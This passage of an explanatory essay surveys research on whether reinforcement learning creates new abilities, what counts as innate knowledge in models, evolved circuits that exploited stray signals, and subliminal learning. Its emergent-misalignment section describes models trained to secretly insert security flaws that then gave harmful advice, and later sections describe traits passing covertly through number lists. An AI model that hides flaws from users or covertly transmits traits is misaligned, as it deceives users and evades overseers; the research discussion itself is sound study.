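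When the researchers replaced the original model's token with the trained model's at each of these positions, accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. It had to, because copying the trained model's choice wherever the two differ reproduces its answer. Their training method, which adjusts only the uncertain positions using a few hundred of the original model's own attempts, is better evidence. Akgül and colleagues report that it matches or beats full reinforcement learning after minutes of training. The method still requires knowing which attempts were correct, so the result shows that a simpler procedure can use the outcome signal, but doesn't show that the signal is unnecessary.

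Even so, a solution can be new although every token in it is familiar. If a solution depends on 20 choices, and the original model would make each one 20% of the time, the chance that it makes all 20 is about one in 100 trillion, so no realistic number of attempts would find it.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanding capability more strictly, as solving a problem that the original model would never solve in any number of attempts. Since language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, hardly any written solution would count as new under this definition. Limiting the number of attempts makes the question more useful, but the answer then depends on the limit.

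The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They pretrained it on chains of steps that each applied one rule. In post-training, it had to reduce a long string to the right single letter, and its reward depended only on the final letter and a valid format. It could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time.

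The pretrained network had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test puzzles. It solved 17.5% of them, but none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard puzzles within 16 attempts. It did this by merging steps, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, which combines the two rules above. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The network also reused them on other puzzles.

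Fine-tuning on successful attempts produced shortcuts too, but many were invalid because this method copies every step, including those that didn't help. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failures. This supports Millidge's view that a few well-aimed bits can matter more than many others. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. In the puzzle, reinforcement learning combined basic steps into shortcuts only if pretraining had organized those steps suitably.

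*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving simpler steps. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% raises that of the task to 60%, so the model can now do a task it almost always failed before, though it has only become more reliable at each step.

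There is also some evidence for new abilities outside puzzles. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents whose training set left out every question that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model still solved some of those questions, though the starting model might have solved some of them too with more attempts.

The conflicting results may come from different starting points. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains that persisted at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just within the model's reach. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning directly after partial pretraining raised success on GSM8K both in one attempt and in 32. When supervised fine-tuning came in between, reinforcement learning still raised success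 in one attempt but lowered it in 32.

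## Which of a trained model's knowledge counts as innate?

Suppose a hiker asks a language model whether it is safe to walk near the edge of a cliff, and the model warns her about loose rock. If we count the model as born when its training began, it learned about this danger from text. If we count it as born when the conversation began, the knowledge is innate, because nothing in the conversation supplied it.

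In a goat, birth comes at roughly the point where natural selection has done its work and the goat's own learning takes over. A language model takes shape in several stages, and birth could come before or after almost any of them:

| Stage | Fixed beforehand | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the architecture | What engineers know about the task | The layout of units and connections |
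| Setting the initial weights | The architecture | Usually random numbers |
| Pretraining | The architecture, initial weights and training method | Language and knowledge of the world, from text |
| Post-training | The pretrained weights | Changes in behaviour, from examples and rewards |
| Conversation | All the weights | Whatever the user writes, until the conversation ends |

An architecture can contain assumptions about the world in general, though it contains no facts about cliffs. Suppose one layer of a network turns a 32 × 32 pixel image into another grid of the same size. If every input connects to every output, the layer needs 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 detector needs only nine, because it uses the same nine weights at every position. The engineers have built in the assumption that things look much the same wherever they appear, and training can't remove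 it.

A new network usually starts with random weights and can't do anything useful, but it can inherit weights instead. In *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023), Feng, Wang and colleagues bred simulated agents that had to cross obstacles. Each generation had 50 agents, which trained by reinforcement learning for 50 episodes. The researchers then compared the agents in random groups of three, and the winners passed some layers of their networks on to the next generation.

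After 100 generations, newborn agents inherited the last two of their six layers from these ancestors and had random weights in the rest. Before they had learned anything, they moved slowly towards the finishing line, and their penalty for large movements was 7% of that for agents with entirely random weights. They also learned faster than agents that started from scratch, even on four kinds of obstacle that their ancestors had never met. Agents that received a complete pretrained network did well at first, but on two of the new obstacles they ended up worse than agents that started from scratch.

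If we count an agent as born just before its first episode, its slow walk towards the line is innate, even though its ancestors learned it. They passed the skill on directly, which animals can't do through their genes. In the early 1990s, Ackley and Littman's simulated animals already inherited weights for choosing their movements, although Feng and colleagues believe their own later work was the first to give machines instincts.

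Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Someone who studies only post-training can reasonably treat that knowledge as innate, because the model already has it when post-training starts. Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards then adds new knowledge or mainly changes how the model uses what it already has.

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the model keeps the results of its calculations on every token so far. If the hiker mentions that the path collapsed yesterday, the model can use this in its next answer. Patel compared the two kinds of storage in *AGI is still a decade away*, his 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token of conversation, or 35 million times as much.

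These figures measure storage, not information. A token carries fewer than 17 bits, and the 320 kilobytes hold what the network has computed from that token and the ones before it. The comparison still fits Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context window. He calls what the weights retain "a hazy recollection".

### Does pretraining resemble evolution or a lifetime?

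A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. Karpathy takes this as evidence that evolution builds a great deal into animals, by a process that AI developers don't know how to repeat. They train networks to imitate text instead. He calls this pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a network a lot of built-in knowledge before reinforcement learning begins.

Patel objected that the genomic bottleneck has no counterpart in pretraining, because a model's weights are equivalent to a finished brain. He suggested that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from the text of a conversation. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the procedures, because he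 thinks models rely on memory too much.

Patel is right about the bottleneck, but his division is too sharp for animals, because a goat that avoids the first steep drop it encounters has inherited more than a way of learning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who worked on the genomic bottleneck model, argued in 2019 that training an artificial network has to accomplish what both evolution and lifetime learning do for an animal. If so, pretraining may have no single counterpart in an animal's life.

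Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a bad guide to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly start growing much faster and the methods for controlling it fail. People who expect one often point to human history, in which brains evolved slowly and human achievements then grew very quickly.

Pope attributes that explosion to human culture, which let some of what people learned survive their deaths. Animals learn throughout their lives, but without culture their learning is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the population's genes remains. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned passed into culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than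 biological evolution. This estimate is very rough because it counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection.

AI developers use gradient descent to change the weights of one large network directly, and they keep the result. They don't discard billions of steps of learning for each step of an outer process, so Pope sees no comparable body of lost learning that an AI could suddenly gain. Some researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. In one method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

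Pope also regards ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs", because people today have learned from modern surroundings since birth. He therefore rejects the idea that people evolved in one environment and now operate in another, like a model that meets unfamiliar inputs after release. By the same reasoning, a goat raised in a barn and a goat raised on a mountain are two runs from nearly the same starting point. On this view, the equivalent of birth for a model comes before pretraining, and nearly everything in its weights is learned.

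*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that Pope claims human history supports nobody's forecast, including his own. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for instance if AI systems did much of the research.

One critic replied that evolution had never thrown away as much as Pope supposes. Animals also pass on information through imitation, through hormones before birth, and by altering their surroundings. If these channels already existed, the human explosion needs another explanation, such as a chance discovery that let culture spread and improve by itself. The critic thinks we understand the event too poorly to rule out something similar in AI. Pope's defenders answer that these channels carry little general knowledge without language. For example, a monkey can pass on its fear of snakes by showing terror, but it can't explain what a snake bite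 does.

The critic's point about ignorance weakens Pope's strongest claim, that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts about AI. His account of training holds up better, but it doesn't cover what happens after release. A model normally loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. Another critic therefore expects ability to rise rapidly if someone finds a reliable way for models to keep learning on their own. Developers can already save conversations and train on them, so the loss is less complete than for most animals.

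### How much should engineers build in?

Rich Sutton, a co-author of the textbook with the cliff grid, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) against building more knowledge into a network's starting point. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computing power work best in the long run. Building in human knowledge can help for a while, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and the hand-built parts make it harder to take advantage of that.

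Marcus (2020) replied in *The Next Decade in AI* that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed problems, whereas everyday reasoning is open-ended. Marcus illustrated the value of built-in structure with a simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0. The network correctly copies 0110, which was not in its training data, but turns 1111 into 1110.

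The learning rule explains the mistake. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the last digit's input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to produce 0 there. A network that used the same weight for every digit, as a convolutional layer uses the same detector at every position, could learn to copy the last digit from examples of the others.

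Marcus wanted AI systems to reason with detailed internal models of the world. Without them, he wrote, AI would "forever resemble GPT-2", a language model from 2019. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Much larger models now answer such questions easily, although nobody built in a model of frogs or logs. His prediction has therefore failed, at least for simple cases. His argument that built-in structure lets a system learn more from fewer examples has held up better.

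Zador similarly argued from biology that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, not from clever learning. He concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to how a network is wired before it learns.

Convolution's built-in assumption about images can substitute for training data, which is useful when data are scarce. In 2020, a team at Google tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how to relate them, with much less built in about the layout of images. After training on about 1.3 million images, the transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million, they did better. This result fits Sutton's lesson, but it also shows why an animal with few chances to learn would benefit from inherited structure.

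The game-playing program AlphaZero is a harder case. The company DeepMind had described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, because it didn't study human games. AlphaZero didn't either, but its engineers gave it the rules, convolutional layers suited to a board, and a procedure for searching possible sequences of moves. Because it had the rules, it never had to learn what a move would do. A successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and matched AlphaZero at Go and chess, but it still had the search procedure. AlphaZero is therefore a poor example of learning from nothing, but it isn't a strong objection to Sutton either, since search is one of the general methods he recommends.

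According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed now want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". By that standard, pretraining on human text is another way of building in what people know. Karpathy answers that animals don't learn everything from their own experience either, because evolution has already prepared them.

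### Installing a bias on purpose

Hu, Petty and colleagues estimate that language models need 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person does. Several teams have tried to narrow this gap by giving a network an inductive bias before training it on any ordinary language.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) set out to build a network that prefers simple rules. They began with a program that generates small artificial languages, favoring simple ones. One language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some of the strings, and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better, and repeated this for thousands of languages.

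Each copy learns briefly inside an outer process that then discards it, which is close to the arrangement Pope says developers avoid. But the outer process gets much more information than natural selection does, because it uses each copy's errors to calculate how to change the starting weights.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 held-out languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to do equally well. They then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing among. The network with the installed bias scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of 0.006 bits per word. With smaller networks and a thirty-second of the text, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference of about 0.16 bits. The installed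 bias helped more when experience was scarce, as an inborn bias should. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) extends the method from languages to concepts.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) disputes that this method installs a prior at all. It points out that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas McCoy and Griffiths only chose a good starting point for the network and then trained it on each artificial language for 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the network kept improving on its training strings but got worse on new ones.

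They also tested whether the network could count. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They trained the network on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As. It correctly predicted where a string would end for up to 38 As, but failed on longer ones. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct for up to 45 As. A learner that had found the rule would be right for any number. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this because their test used only the 25 most common strings in each language, which are mostly short.

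The network did handle strings well beyond the longest it had seen, so it had learned more than a list of examples. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer an explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They found that this kind of training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simplicity. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000.

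The network had an advantage before it was trained on the new language, so the advantage was innate at that stage, whether or not one calls it a prior. But a bias in the starting weights is less permanent than one in the architecture, because later training can overwrite the weights. Weight sharing in a convolutional layer, for example, remains however long the network is trained.

A simpler method is to train a network on an artificial language and then on ordinary text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did this in *Injecting structural hints* (2023) with a network about the size of GPT-2, which then learned English, Japanese or Basque. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues used the method to find out which artificial languages help most. They thought a good one should have a layered structure, as sentences do, and be simple enough for a transformer, the usual architecture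 of a language model, to learn reliably.

Their best language used 64 kinds of bracket. Every opening bracket has a partner, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". They trained a model with 160 million weights on these strings for 500 steps, then on web text for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. It predicted text better than a model that had spent the first 500 steps on more web text. It also became better at judging which sentences were grammatical, while the extra web text brought no such improvement. Random strings made the model worse, and so did too much training on brackets.

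The brackets contain no words, so the model can't have learned any facts from them. But it acquired attention heads, components that pick out relevant earlier tokens, and these remained important when it processed English grammar. Retinal waves may do something similar for a mouse. A model with a billion weights reached the same error with 33% fewer tokens when it was trained on brackets first. That model was trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of text, roughly a ten-thousandth of what was used for Llama 3, and the benefit may shrink when data is plentiful, as it did for convolution.

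### Newborn chicks and vision models

Comparisons of how quickly animals and networks learn are usually unfair, because the two have seen very different things. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this by controlling what chicks see from the moment they hatch. In one experiment, each chick spent its first week in a chamber whose screens showed a single object from a 60-degree range of viewpoints. The researchers then showed the object from 11 new ranges, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. The chicks had imprinted on the first object, so they tended to stay near it, showing that they could recognize it from new angles.

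In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood reproduced the chamber in a video game engine. They recorded what an animal moving through it would see, and trained vision transformers on the recordings. The networks started with random weights and received no labels during this training. They learned by treating images that came close together in time as views of the same thing. Like the chicks, they learned to recognize the object from new viewpoints.

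This comparison treats both learners as born just before they see their first image. It suggests that a chick wouldn't need inborn knowledge of how objects look from different sides, because its visual experience contains enough information to learn this. It doesn't show that chicks learn it that way, since an inherited mechanism could produce the same choices.

The researchers also gave the networks an inductive bias, the rule about images close together in time, and had to train a separate classifier with labels to find out what the networks could distinguish. The chicks needed no classifier, because they inherit the tendency to imprint.

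## Can knowledge enter through data or wiring that was never meant to carry it?

Justin Wood's laboratory chose everything its chicks could see, but few systems develop under such close control. A circuit or network changes in response to whatever affects it, including influences its designers didn't know about or had tried to remove.

### A circuit that used more than its wires

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a chip made of small logic cells that software can reconfigure. 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and a signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of a tone lasted roughly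 100,000 times as long.

The first generation was 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 were made by recombining and mutating high-scoring strings. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

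The score was an outcome signal, and its details mattered greatly. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, because small improvements earned nothing. The measuring device also responded slightly to the frequency of its input, so a useless circuit that just connected the input to the output could earn points. Thompson had to adjust the formula until such circuits scored zero.

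To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells in the working part. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. One was essential although its result went to no other cell. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

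The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the best string onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another string from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures it had evolved in, but it began to make mistakes when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C and when Thompson opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C.

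The 1,800 bits therefore did not fully describe the circuit. They worked only together with physical properties of the chip that nobody had listed, and selection had favoured strings that suited those properties.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The unplanned influences in Thompson's experiment came from inside the chip, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that used a signal from elsewhere in the room. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. The circuits had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if the output was only noise.

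Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but didn't oscillate stably when the researchers examined them. These circuits had apparently been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and the waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

A radio needs an aerial, and here the metal tracks on the circuit board served as one. They led to an open switch whose very high electrical resistance made the circuits sensitive to tiny signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

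Layzell's circuits came to depend on other equipment too. Some stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current had been flowing through it to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Such a circuit worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. The researchers think it needed some initial condition, such as a leftover electric charge, that only this order produced.

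The radio waves influenced the design of these circuits through the score. A circuit that picked them up scored higher and contributed more to the next generation, much as a goat that stops at edges leaves more descendants. If the computers had been off, those circuits would have scored worse and others would have spread. The wiring therefore reflects the fact that computers were running in the laboratory, although nobody included that fact in the task.

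Bird and Layzell compare the radio with a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. He rewarded good performance with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day, one device came to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Others came to detect magnetism or acidity.

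From these two cases, Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a new kind of sensor, because its programmer has to specify in advance everything that can affect the simulated circuit. This is convincing for radio waves, which a program contains only if somebody writes them in. But a program may still learn things its programmer doesn't know. Language models run on ordinary digital hardware and receive only text, and a collection of texts can imply facts that its authors never noticed.

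### A city that no sentence names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn a fact that is spread over thousands of examples and stated in none. They gave five well-known cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between each coded city and known ones. One example gave the distance from "City 50337", the code name for Paris, to Sydney as 16,900 km.

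One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second circle generally crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which point is right. So the examples determine the location together, but no single example does. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, to keep the model from getting the answer from a close neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorized in pretraining.

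After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each coded city, the researchers asked it which cities the codes stood for. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer in further questions. When it had to choose a typical food of the city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57%. Training had included no questions of either kind.

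A model might often output "Paris" regardless of the code, so the researchers also measured how often it gave each answer when they asked about the wrong code. A model that had learned only the list of five cities would be right about 20% of the time. They also trained ten models with different sets of codes, which makes it unlikely that the result came from a chance association between one number and Paris.

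The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it reason in writing, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. If the ordinary model can't infer a city from distances in its prompt, the fine-tuned model probably doesn't do so by recalling distances when asked. More likely, training had already connected the code with Paris. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since fine-tuning used many more examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped.

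Gradient descent could make such a connection without anything like deliberate inference. The pretrained network already contains a lot of information about where Paris is. A change that makes it treat the code like the word "Paris" reduces the error on thousands of distances at once, whereas memorizing a single distance reduces the error only on that one. Treutlein and colleagues left the mechanism for later work, so this explanation is only plausible.

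The method also worked when the evidence was only statistical. In one task, each model was trained to predict the flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

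Results were worse when the hidden fact was more complex. Models trained on input-output pairs could write down simple rules such as "add 14", and even "add 883", but had trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. They beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting the results of two learned rules, but by only 6 points when applying one learned rule to the result of another. They also did poorly, though better than chance, when the data came from two rules at once and neither had a name. A name such as "City 50337" may help by giving the network something to attach the fact to.

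GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Both are old models, so their failures are weak evidence about what current ones can infer. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers built each dataset around a few hidden facts, whereas ordinary text mixes hints about such facts with a lot of irrelevant material.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Besides facts with definite answers, like the coded cities, training data can imply what kind of author would write it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The broad change didn't occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

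That control suggests the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. A programmer who hides a flaw from a customer is probably careless or malicious, while one who writes the same flaw for a class is being helpful. A pretrained model has learned from text by many kinds of people, so a general shift towards a malicious author would make the hidden flaws more probable, even though the examples never mention malice.

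In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the shift as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. So the result depends on what the model was like beforehand as well as on the new data. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

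However, Soligo and colleagues produced such a model in 2026 by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The broad change is therefore one of several ways to fit the data, and ordinary training tends to reach it first.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

Insecure code has some connection with bad intentions, but in subliminal learning the training data has no apparent connection with what the model learns from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

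Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

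Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with 10,000 lists and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% when training and testing both used its standard opening instruction, which calls it Qwen, and in 97.9% when both used one that calls it ChatGPT. Some students added remarks such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so they had learned more than a single word. But a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

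Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so researchers compare students whose teacher had the preference with students whose teacher didn't. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, keeping every number but destroying the order. This greatly weakened the transfer of the preference in GPT-4.1 nano.

This much data could easily hold a preference. A three-digit number can carry almost ten bits, so 10,000 lists of ten numbers could hold nearly a million bits, and picking out one of 16 animals takes only four bits. It is harder to explain why the student connects these numbers with owls when no person would.

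### Why the same starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small, easier-to-analyse network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs changed too, because all the outputs depended on the same earlier layers.

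The student began with the same random weights as the teacher. It learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, and never received a digit or a label. Cloud and colleagues report that it could then recognize over half of the digits, compared with 10% by guessing. A student that started from different random weights didn't learn the digits.

A proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why the shared start helps, at least for one very small step of gradient descent. In a simple example, a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. One step of training moves the teacher's weights to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, which raises a hidden output, 2*a* + *b*, from 0 to 0.5.

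The student learns only from an unrelated visible output, *a* − *b*. That output is 0.1 for the teacher and 0 for the student, so the student's error is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent changes the student's *a* by 0.05 and its *b* by −0.05. Although *b* has moved the wrong way, the student's hidden output still rises from 0 to 0.05.

This is no accident of the numbers. To measure how far two steps point the same way, one multiplies the changes to each weight and adds up the products. For small steps, the result is:

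overlap = learning rate × (teacher's change in the visible output)²

In the example, both sides equal 0.005. A square can't be negative, so the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's. Since the teacher's step improved the hidden task, a small student step that overlaps positively with it also improves the task, whatever the visible output is about.

The overlap would be zero if the visible output were *a* − 2*b*. The teacher's step wouldn't change that output, so the student would learn nothing. The argument also fails if the student and teacher start from different points. If the student starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, its visible output is 1, while the teacher's is still 0.1. Training then mostly corrects the difference between the two starting points, and the student's hidden output falls from 2 to 1.55.

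*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the student's first training step. After that, the student can match the teacher's visible outputs while its weights move in directions unrelated to the hidden task. A teacher that has moved further from its starting weights gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that very few extra outputs can convey only a small part of the change in the shared layers.

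The proof shows that a shared start is enough for transfer to begin under these conditions. It doesn't show that every transfer needs one, and later experiments suggest that some don't.

### Do the models have to match?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose training histories they could compare. Some had the same starting weights but read the same texts in a different order, and others differed in the weights, the order or both. The teachers' numbers passed on a preference in every combination, but much more weakly when the models differed. The middle column shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any of the control students did, and the last shows the typical increase among those students:

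| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of texts | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of texts | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. The strongest transfers between different models often took so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Still, these results count against the claim that a shared start is necessary.

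Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can be carried by a simple statistic, how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. They drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. The resulting lists had no meaningful order, but they kept 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and only 5–36% in OLMo models.

This conflicts with the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano and with a theory in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). That paper treats the teacher as essentially a random network, which turns a preference into a pattern that only a matching network can trace back to the preference. If so, even a small disturbance of the pattern, such as shuffling, should destroy the signal. The theory fits the larger models better than it fits Pythia. Perhaps some models express a preference mainly through which numbers they produce most often, and others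 through the order of the numbers.

Text can pass preferences between unrelated models more easily than lists of numbers can. In experiments on a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a careful reader can often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers, so the student may be learning from the meaning of the text, as in the experiment with the coded cities.

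### What the student learns from the numbers

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation, that a model's output links certain words with certain numbers. For instance, if making "owl" more likely also makes 087 more likely, training on 087 might make "owl" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred to students trained only on numbers without such links. They traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different next tokens.

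*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between the word and the number could mean several things. The two might become likely together, or the network might represent them similarly. It might be possible to read the animal from the network's internal state, or that state might cause the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed pattern that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activity when it was instructed to love an animal. Removing this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the transfer. Training gave the student a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's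 preference for the animal. This is good causal evidence that one pattern accounts for much of the effect in the models they tested.

The theory also predicts which preferences will transfer. When Blank and colleagues added each animal's pattern directly to Qwen, four of the 16 patterns never changed the model's favourite animal, and none of those four preferences transferred through numbers. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strong each teacher's preference was.

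The student doesn't always acquire exactly what the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that preferences for similar things rose together. Sometimes a related preference rose more than the one the teacher had.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that an ability can also be transferred. The teacher had learned to predict numbers in a particular task, and the student learned to do this from lists of ordinary words and some answers to general requests. It worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, rather than just the words the teacher chose. The probabilities contain far more information than the words, which may be why they are needed to transfer a complex ability but not a liking for owls.

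### Is it an artifact of the training method?

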